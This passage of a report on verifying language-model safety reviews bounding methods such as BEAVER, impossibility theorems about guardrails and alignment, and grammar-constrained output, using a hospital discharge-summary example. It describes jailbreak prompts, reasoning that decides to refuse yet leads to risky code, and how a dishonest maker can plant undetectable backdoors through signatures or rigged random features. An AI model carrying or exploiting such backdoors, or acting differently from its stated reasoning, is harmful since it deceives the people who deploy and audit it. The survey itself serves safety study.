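Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2, or C with probability 0.1. After A, the answer ends there with probability 0.9, and the oracle accepts the answer "A". After B, it ends there with probability 0.5, and the oracle rejects the answer "B".

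| Step | Forward passes so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the possible first tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Find what can follow A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept the answer "A" (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) | 2 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Find what can follow B | 3 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Reject the answer "B" (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10) | 3 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The unresolved probability is 0.27, of which 0.07 comes from longer answers that begin with A, 0.10 from longer answers that begin with B, and 0.10 from all answers that begin with C. Even if all of these were acceptable, the total probability of an acceptable answer would be only 0.90. Three forward passes are therefore enough to prove that a requirement of at least 95% acceptable answers fails and that a requirement of 60% holds. It is not yet known whether a requirement of 80% holds, so BEAVER would have to explore further.

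The user chooses a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved item has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial answer per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes. Adding a token can never make a text more probable, so any such method must expand every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. The theorem covers only the number of passes needed to reach the tolerance, so expanding partial answers in another order could still produce a verdict on a particular prompt sooner.

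Vocabularies are too large for BEAVER to keep every continuation. It keeps at most 500 tokens at each step and adds the probability of the discarded ones to the upper bound, so the bounds remain sound. The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are fixed. In practice they varied slightly from run to run, and repeating the test changed the verdict on three to six prompts out of 300.

### What BEAVER found

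Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five names with their email addresses, and the model has to supply the address for a sixth name. The oracle rejects any answer that contains one of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. In the code task, the model continues a program from just before a line that a benchmark had labelled insecure, and the oracle is a set of rules for spotting insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and a small classifier called Detoxify scores the result. Answers were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

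Every prompt also contained adversarial instructions, such as telling the model that refusal was not an option. BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if it could prove that more than 10% of the probability went to unacceptable answers, and as safe if it could prove that no more than 10% did. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts out of 300.

| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
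|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's results on one task did not reliably predict its results on another. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but about as many as Gemma-3-12B for code. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on both tasks, so a company that adopts an open-weight model could run such a test itself.

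Wadhwa and colleagues report that, for toxicity, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. For code the ratio was 1.2, and for privacy the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, although sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes. The sampling method was unusual. It draws random answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers drawn, so it makes little progress when the probability is spread over thousands of wordings.

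A Clopper-Pearson test would probably have done much better. With a budget of 2,500 forward passes, it could sample about 78 answers of 32 tokens, and 13 unacceptable answers out of 78 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability exceeds 10%. On the average toxicity prompt, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's probability went to toxic answers, so a sample of 78 would usually contain about 50. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary statistics is that its result for a prompt doesn't have a 5% risk of error.

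Wadhwa and colleagues combined BEAVER with Clopper-Pearson intervals to extend its results from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. For privacy, they generated 10,000 prompts by inserting random extra instructions into an adversarial text, drew 300 of them and counted how many BEAVER certified as risky. The count for Gemma-3-12B was 145, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 42.6% to 54.1% for the share of risky prompts in the whole set. The lower bound was higher for the other four models, so at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the privacy task are risky for every model. The introduction to *BEAVER* extends this figure to all three tasks, but the detailed results don't support that, since the lowest bound was 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

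Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to test whether answers follow from the reasoning that comes before them. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people often judge a model's safety by reading it. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models, and bounded the probability of an acceptable answer after each chain. In the toxicity task, a risky answer seldom followed a chain that ended in a decision to refuse. It did so after 6 of 103 such chains for one model and 9 of 301 for the other.

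The results for code were much worse. Of the chains whose draft code passed the oracle, 11 of 49 led to a certified risky answer for one model and 80 of 164 for the other. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed only because it stopped before the dangerous line, which the answer then added. Someone who read the reasoning would therefore have missed the risk.

### Lower bounds on harm and restricted models

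In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues published a method that searches the same kind of tree, but only for harmful answers. They compare the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, and use the average difference to guess which partial answers are likely to become harmful. The search expands the partial answers that score well on both this measure and probability. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. This bound holds even if bad guesses make the search inefficient, because it includes only the probabilities of answers that the oracle has labelled harmful.

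This method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, since the unexplored part of the tree could contain any amount of harm. The lower bounds in the experiments ranged from zero to only about one in a million. One prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle checked for the names of three chemicals. The lower bound was about 1 in 2.4 million when the model sampled at temperature 1 from its ten most likely tokens. With the same computing budget, Clopper-Pearson gave an interval from 0 to 0.052. Together the two results leave a wide range, but the lower bound establishes that the probability isn't zero.

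Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For toxicity on Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky and the search certified 20. The test suited BEAVER because a prompt counted as risky only if more than 10% of the probability went to unacceptable answers, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harms. At the tolerances it used, BEAVER would leave those harms among the unresolved answers.

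Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, leave out most of the tree of possible outputs. At each step, their program, LLMchecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a chosen limit. It sends all other tokens to a single dead end. Storm, an established program, then calculates the exact probability, within this reduced tree, of an event such as the appearance of a word associated with men.

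The result is exact only for the restricted model. If LLMchecker keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, it may examine only 0.8⁵ of the total, or about 33%. With this setting, it calculated a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B would continue "The player won because" with male-associated words. The true figure could be as high as 0.7, because the calculation ignores the discarded branches. BEAVER avoids this error by counting discarded probability in its upper bound. Building and checking even the reduced tree of five-token continuations for Mistral-7B took about 13 hours.

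### How far a certificate extends beyond the tested prompts

A bound for one prompt can be useless for another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 28% for "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?"

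Results for a distribution of prompts cover more, but someone has to choose the distribution. *Lumos* (2025) reports bounds for individual requests combined with random jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. For Qwen3-4B, the probability of a safe answer was at least 0.79 for some requests and at most 0.21 for others. An average over the requests would therefore depend heavily on how often each one appeared. The 42% in the privacy task has a similar limitation, because Wadhwa and colleagues built the prompts to provoke leaks, and ordinary users would send very different ones.

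The verdicts also depend on the sampling settings. BEAVER's main results are for a temperature of 1. When Wadhwa and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with software that always chose the most probable token, 163 of the 300 verdicts in the code task changed, mostly from undecided to safe. The hospital would have to run the verification with the settings it actually uses.

### The oracle's mistakes

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. BEAVER's proofs are therefore about the oracle's labels, which may differ from what people care about. In the privacy task, for example, the oracle matches character strings, so it counts a correct address as a leak whether the model memorised it or guessed it from the person's name and the pattern of the other addresses.

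A classifier's threshold is also a matter of choice. In an earlier test of 318 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, raising the Detoxify score that counted as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts certified as risky from 243 to 201. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine benchmarks too. This is true, but a reader may trust a mathematical proof more than a benchmark score and overlook that both depend on the same classifier.

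Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the oracle's own error rate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, where the oracle is a language model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. They fine-tune this judge and compress the changes to its weights into a short code, in one case using only 80 bits for the stored numbers. A code of 80 bits can describe at most 2⁸⁰ different judges, so with enough labelled examples it becomes unlikely that any of them could do well on the examples by luck and badly on new answers. The bound is the judge's error on the examples plus a penalty that grows with the length of the code and shrinks with the number of examples.

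On a benchmark of about 300,000 examples, Lamb and colleagues certified with 95% confidence that the judges' error rates were at most 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. These figures are too high for many uses. If a judge rejects 1% of a model's answers and is wrong about at most 17% of all the answers, up to 18% of the answers could be unacceptable. The bound also applies only if the benchmark's labels are correct and the model that writes the answers, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same.

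### Long answers

A discharge summary is several hundred tokens long, and the number of plausible summaries grows exponentially with their length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this growth by the effective number of choices a model has for its next token. In models trained to follow instructions, this number can be as low as 1.2 at the beginning of an answer. If it stayed at 1.2, there would be about 340 typical answers of 32 tokens, but about 4 × 10³⁹ of 500 tokens. Each of the longer answers would have a tiny probability, so BEAVER would leave nearly all of them unresolved.

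The problem already appears in answers of 32 tokens. In the reasoning experiment, BEAVER could certify a safe answer after only 1 of the 301 reasoning chains in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had decided to refuse. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and most wordings had probabilities below the tolerance. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance tenfold reduced the average gap between the bounds from 0.247 to 0.153 but required about five times as many forward passes. The gap would have to be several hundred times smaller to match the bound of 0.0003 from 10,000 clean samples.

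Proving danger is easier than proving safety when an early token can make an answer unacceptable. If a summary recommends a forbidden drug in its first line, the oracle can reject every continuation at once, and the upper bound falls without further exploration. A summary that is acceptable so far can still go wrong in its last sentence, so BEAVER has to follow it to the end. Clopper-Pearson does not have this problem, because its formula depends only on the numbers of answers and failures. Random sampling is therefore the more practical way to bound the failure rate for documents as long as the hospital's.

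### Could these methods find an unknown failure mode?

These methods can find unexpected ways for a model to produce a harm that the oracle already recognises. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues found that harmful answers followed when the model produced the odd token "IAA", which was improbable but regularly among its ten most likely choices. Nobody had to suspect that token in advance, and random sampling would probably have missed it. The discovery gives developers something specific to repair.

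BEAVER counts a failure that the oracle does not recognise as an acceptable answer. In the earlier example of a model that describes injuries more mildly after a complaint, an oracle that checks drugs and allergies would accept the summaries. BEAVER would then add their probability to the lower bound for acceptable answers, so the defective summaries would count as evidence that the system works. To see the pattern, someone would have to compare summaries of similar notes with and without a complaint, and they would be unlikely to do so unless they already suspected that complaints affected the summaries.

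## Do impossibility theorems rule out verification?

Verification fails on real language models mainly because it takes too much computation. Several published theorems seem to show that better algorithms can't fix this. Most of these theorems are correct, but they often rule out less than people conclude from them.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. The second program would run forever if predicted to stop and stop if predicted to run forever, so either prediction would be wrong.

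Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input, not on how the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

The hospital's software can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain fatal dose. For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the dose. The new program prints the dose if and only if P stops, so the checker could tell whether P stops, which Turing proved no checker can do for every program.

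In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI. They assume an oracle-like judge function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Some programs are aligned in this sense and others are not, so no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They also show how to defeat any proposed verifier with a model that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

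### Proofs about one program

Undecidability is a property of a question about infinitely many programs. For a single program the answer is yes or no, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding it. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary compiler is correct, but people proved that CompCert is. Its developers made the proof easier by writing the compiler with it in mind.

The theorem also rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. It allows sound but incomplete methods, such as neural network verifiers, but guarantees that they will sometimes fail to certify a correct program.

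Some facts about a single program still can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. For example, a program could search through every proof from those axioms and print the fatal dose if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never prints the dose. But nobody could prove this from the axioms, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the consistency of such axioms, if they are consistent, can't be proved from the axioms themselves. Engineers have no reason to build software like this, though, and they can avoid most such cases by keeping programs simple.

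Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They stress that the result is about arbitrary models, and acknowledge that they are restating established theorems. They propose starting from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a network that estimates a probability might return 1.3, but a final step that limits the output to the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid answer. For text, the software could run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a standard one it accepts. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

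### What is undecidable about transformers

Rice's theorem covers all programs, and transformers might have been a simpler special case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether this is true of encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and return one number. An encoder accepts a text if it returns 1, and the satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. Many safety questions have this form. For instance, if the hospital used an encoder to approve summaries, it might want to know whether the encoder could approve one with a forbidden dose.

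Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable for a class of idealised encoders. These encoders use hardmax attention, which considers only the tokens with the highest score, whereas softmax gives every token some weight. They also receive the exact position of every token, however long the text is, and calculate without rounding.

The proof uses a puzzle with a set of tile types and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The goal is to build a triangle with one tile in the top row, two in the next, and so on, starting and ending with particular tiles. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether such a triangle exists, because the rows can represent successive states of a computer's memory, and a finished triangle then corresponds to a program that stops.

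Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle as a text, row after row, with one token per tile. They show how to build a four-layer encoder that accepts the text only if it solves the puzzle. The first two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position in the text. In the third layer, attention compares each tile with its neighbours in the same row and with the tile below it. The fourth layer combines the results. A program that could decide whether such an encoder accepts at least one text could therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

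The problem remains undecidable if the encoder rounds its numbers, as long as the number of digits can grow slowly with the length of the text. It becomes decidable when every number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, because the encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations. For encoders whose position codes repeat at regular intervals, Sälzer and colleagues prove that any sufficiently long accepted text contains a stretch that one can delete without changing the result. If such an encoder accepts any text at all, it must also accept one below a certain length, so a program could in principle try every text up to that length.

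### Decidable but intractable

That length can grow exponentially with the size of the encoder. With fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position codes, the satisfiability problem is NEXPTIME-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which may double each time the problem grows by one unit. Mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, whereas one might still exist for NP-complete problems, such as the verification of ReLU networks.

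*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) presents an even harder case. It shows that the satisfiability problem is complete for EXPSPACE when a transformer's attention picks exactly one token at each step. EXPSPACE contains NEXPTIME and consists of the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The proof still works if each token can attend only to earlier ones, much as in a language model. Deciding whether two such transformers accept exactly the same texts is equally hard. A hospital that wanted to prove that fine-tuning had left a filter's verdicts unchanged would face this kind of question.

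The hardness comes from small networks that can count to extremely large numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a series of transformers whose size grows only as a power of *n*, but the shortest text each one accepts has at least 2 to the power of 2ⁿ tokens. For *n* = 10, this is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ tokens. No one could enter a text that long, and real software limits the length of its input.

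Sälzer and colleagues also studied the problem for inputs with a maximum length. It is then NP-complete if one measures its size by that length, and NEXPTIME-complete if one measures it by the number of digits needed to write the length. A limit of 128,000 tokens takes only six digits to write, which explains the difference. The first measure seems more relevant to a hospital that knows the input limit, and it puts the problem in the same class as the verification of ReLU networks.

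The models in these theorems differ from deployed models in other ways too. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their results hold for softmax. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Sälzer and others proved undecidability for softmax transformers without position codes, provided that precision has no fixed limit, whereas the hardware that runs a real model fixes its precision.

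Undecidability does not apply to a finite machine, because a program could check every possible input and eventually finish. But this may take far too long. A computer that checked a billion billion inputs per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to check every ten-token input from a vocabulary of 100,000.

Melo and colleagues argue that verifying any finite computer would take a much larger one, which an even larger one would then have to verify. This is true of a checker that lists every state, but a proof can cover many states at once, as α,β-CROWN's proofs about image classifiers do.

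An agent may run forever, because the program around the model can keep calling it, even though each call ends when the answer reaches a maximum length. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps, which restores decidability. They suggest that a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps is tractable, compared with the 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states of a one-megabit memory. Running 2⁸⁰ steps would still take 38 million years at a billion steps per second, or two weeks on a machine a billion times faster.

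### Vassilev's argument against guardrails

A guardrail is a filter or rule that tries to block harmful prompts or answers. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argued that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev published the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In June, NIST, the US standards institute where he works, presented it as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules. The argument runs as follows:

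1. A prompt can be any string of characters, of any length.
2. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence about the weather and an instruction to ignore it.
3. A guardrail is a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.
4. For any number *n*, only finitely many programs are at most *n* bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompt *x*, it is therefore true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
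5. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this for some *x*. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs and output the first such *x* it found. Writing *n* into the search program takes only about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough *n*, the search program is shorter than *n* bits, but it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction.
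6. For every checker there is therefore a truth that it cannot verify, so some adversarial prompts evade any policy.

Most of this argument applies Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to forbidden prompts. The mistake is in the last step. The checker cannot verify how long a program must be to output *x*, but a guardrail can block *x* without that information.

Suppose the hospital forbids every prompt that contains the word "morphine". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for many of them nobody can prove the length of the shortest program that outputs them. But a program of a few lines can block exactly these prompts by searching for the word. The proof would apply equally to this policy, which no prompt can evade, so it cannot establish that every policy can be evaded.

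Another difficulty is that the search program goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so, as written, it needs a method for recognising them. If such a method exists, a guardrail can use it. Searching through all strings instead could repair the proof, but then the unprovable statement would have even less to do with the policy.

Vassilev also gives a version for systems that limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as confirmation of the theorem, although the theorem is about true statements. A length limit also makes the set of forbidden prompts finite, so a list of them would in principle be a perfect guardrail, though in practice it would usually be far too long to write.

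The premises don't describe most deployed guardrails either. A typical guardrail is a classifier that reads a prompt and returns a score, without checking any proof. There seems to be no published criticism of Vassilev's proof, but these gaps are serious enough that one shouldn't rely on its conclusion.

His practical advice has better support. He recommends that organisations keep looking for prompts that get past their guardrails, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to recover from successful attacks. The article cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate, which is a good reason to follow the advice whether or not the theorem is true.

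### When a perfect guardrail can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more careful result about guards, which are filters on a model's outputs. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell for every string whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted strings.

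A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, so it can have an exact guard. A policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic is undecidable, as is one that forbids every program that would carry out a harmful action if run. Melo and colleagues make their policy decidable by assuming a judge that a computer can run. In their result, the judge can check any single output, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model always satisfies the judge.

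Real language models don't meet the theorem's main condition, because software limits the length of their answers. The forbidden answers then form a finite set, so an exact guard exists even if the general policy is undecidable. But Amer and colleagues prove that for such a policy no single algorithm can construct the exact guard for every length limit.

The theorem also counts mistakes regardless of how often they happen. Suppose a finite set of answers accounts for more than 99% of the probability. A guard could pass the permitted answers in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden answer, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, though building it would require finding out which answers in the set are permitted.

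A low average error is less reassuring when attackers choose the prompts. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, at least one use in 2,000 produces a forbidden output, however well the guard performs for everyone else. Amer and colleagues also cite work by Ball and others showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, an exact filter can exist even when no efficient filter does. This limit is probably more relevant to a deployed system than undecidability.

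### The unverifiability of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of such a system infallibly, completely and tractably. The paper defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and can modify itself without a fixed limit. Safety is a non-trivial property of the system's behaviour.

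Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem for unlimited inputs. He adds that any formal theory adequate for reasoning about an AGI must contain ordinary arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem leaves some true safety claims unprovable in that theory. Both points are correct, but they show only that a verifier for all such systems must sometimes fail, not that the safety of a particular system is unprovable.

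Gumbau Mezquita then argues against Melo and colleagues' proposal to restrict AI to finite systems that always stop. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita treats each hardware configuration as a finite structure and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem requires that there be no upper limit on the size of the structures. A data centre has a fixed amount of memory, so it has only finitely many possible configurations. The question is therefore decidable, although checking every configuration would take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could in principle verify one fixed system at one moment.

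Gumbau Mezquita's results on self-modification are about whether a system will still have a safety property after it next changes itself. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can predict this for every system. The problem doesn't arise for the hospital's model, because its weights stay the same until someone replaces them, and the hospital could then verify the new version. For a system that does modify itself, developers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as giving up generality. That follows from his definition, but a system restricted in this way could still do a great deal.

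He also argues that supervision by another AI leads to an endless regress, because any supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI. This seems doubtful, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A small program could check a safety proof written by a far more capable system. The regress would arise only if the supervisor had to judge every possible system without a proof.

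### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The results so far leave room for a proof about one particular model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved a different kind of limit. It applies to someone in the hospital's position, who receives a finished model from a maker who may be dishonest. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

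Their more general construction uses digital signatures. The maker keeps a secret key that creates signatures, while anyone with a public key can check them. The maker adds to the classifier a component that checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. If it finds one, it changes the answer. Otherwise the classifier works normally. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

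This construction works for any classifier, but only if the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give other constructions that are undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and the training data. One applies to networks that use random Fourier features. To train such a network, the maker draws many random directions, calculates a cosine for each from the input, and trains only the weights that combine the cosines.

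The dishonest maker leaves the data and the training procedure alone and changes only the random draws. The directions contain a hidden pattern, so that adding a secret list of numbers to any input shifts the angle in nearly every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of the cosine, since

cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

The weighted sum also changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Distinguishing these directions from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

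The theorem limits robustness proofs. Every input to the backdoored classifier has a slightly altered version that receives the wrong answer, so a sound verifier can never certify that classifier as robust. Suppose honest classifiers of the same kind are robust, and a fast, sound verifier certified half of them. Running it would then be an efficient test for the backdoor, and the theorem rules out any such test. A fast, sound verifier must therefore refuse to certify nearly all the honest classifiers too.

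The proof that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a tester who can read the weights covers simple networks with random features, not large transformers trained in the usual way. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the approach in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Their method assumes that the maker has obfuscated the network, meaning rewritten it so that its inner workings are unintelligible, and the extension to language models needs a further assumption about hiding messages in text. Known methods of obfuscation with this level of security are much too slow for a large model. The theorems show only that such backdoors are possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether makers can plant lasting backdoors in ordinary language models.

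Undetectability applies to tests of the finished model. A buyer who could supervise the training, including the source of its random numbers, could prevent the attack on random Fourier features. The hospital cannot supervise the training of a model it downloads.

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks whose correct answers have a known mathematical structure. The idea is easiest to see in arithmetic that wraps around after 100, so that 101 counts as 0. Suppose the correct answer for *x* is always 3*x*, and the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, including *x* = 2. Instead of giving the model 2, the user draws a random number *r*, gives the model *x* + *r* and *r* separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If *r* is 5, the calculation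 is

21 − 15 = 6

This is the right answer for *x* = 2. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number, so the chance that either one produces a wrong answer is at most 2%. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result lowers the risk further. The method works however well the maker has hidden the backdoor, but it needs a formula relating the answers to different inputs, and no such formula is known for discharge summaries.

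### Comparing the results

For the hospital, the backdoor theorem is the most worrying of these results because it limits what the adopter of a single finished model can find out about it. The complexity results show that verification can take a great deal of computation, though they cover only the hardest cases. The undecidability results matter less in practice because they depend on unlimited inputs, unlimited precision or a verifier that must handle every possible program.

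| Result | Main assumptions | What it excludes | Practical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, as Melo and colleagues apply it | Arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory | A verifier that is always right about every model | Low for one model, or for models designed to be provable |
| Undecidability in Sälzer and colleagues | Hardmax attention, texts of any length, precision that can grow | An algorithm that decides for every encoder whether it accepts any text | Low, because real systems limit both length and precision |
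| Hardness in Sälzer and colleagues and Bergsträßer and colleagues | Idealised attention, texts of any length, fixed precision | A fast algorithm that works for every transformer in the class | Moderate, because particular networks may be easier |
| Vassilev | Guardrails that check proofs | Proofs that certain prompts need long programs | Very low, because the step to adversarial prompts fails |
| Amer and colleagues | A model that can output any string, an undecidable policy | A guard that makes no mistakes | Low to moderate, because mistakes may be rare |
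| Gumbau Mezquita | A system that can compute anything and modify itself freely | A verifier for all such systems and their future versions | Low while the weights stay fixed |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest maker | An efficient test that finds every backdoor in a finished classifier | High for adopters in principle, but not proved for ordinary language models |

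## Can the surrounding software and the outputs be verified instead?

Engineers usually verify a large program in parts, by proving that each part does its job and that the parts work together. Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist, argued in *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024) that nobody can do this with a large neural network, because its internal structure has no meaningful relation to its functions. The hospital's model, for example, has no separate allergy component to specify and verify.

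Boiten's objection does not rule out verifying the software around the model. Engineers can treat the model as a component that might output anything, and prove that the surrounding software keeps the system within certain rules regardless. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because they can write that software so that it can be proved to follow those rules. The proof still holds if the model is fine-tuned, is replaced or contains a hidden backdoor, because it assumes nothing about the weights. But it covers only what the surrounding software can recognise or control.

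### Grammars that restrict the output

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts have a permitted form. In constrained generation, before each token is drawn, the software sets the probability of every token that could not lead to a permitted text to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the next item in a discharge summary must be a unit, and the model gives "milligrams" a probability of 0.6, "mg" 0.3 and "mcg" 0.1. If the grammar allows only the two abbreviations, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25.

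*A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the programming interfaces for GPT and Gemini models can already restrict output to a grammar for JSON, a common format for structured data. The paper contrasts this with worked examples in the prompt, retrieved documents, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning, which make errors rarer but do not rule them out. A grammar guarantees the form of the output for every input, provided that the software applies the grammar correctly and the answer ends before reaching the length limit.

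The hospital could use a grammar to control the summary's content as well as its format. For each patient, ordinary code could collect the drug names in the notes and build a grammar that allows only those names in the medication field. This would guarantee that every drug listed in that field also appears in the notes, but the system could still list a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago.

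A grammar can also force a model into a wrong answer. Suppose the dose field accepts only a whole number or the word "null", and the notes give a dose of 0.5 mg. The model begins with "0" with probability 0.9, because it is heading for "0.5", and with "null" with probability 0.1. After "0", it would normally add a decimal point 99% of the time and stop 1% of the time. The grammar forbids the decimal point, so the answer ends there, and the summary gives a dose of 0 mg with probability 0.9. The software could instead draw complete answers and discard those with the wrong form. The probability of "0" would then be only

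(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08

and "null" would have the other 0.92. This takes about nine attempts per answer in the example, but it could take an enormous number for a long document.

### Rules on tool calls

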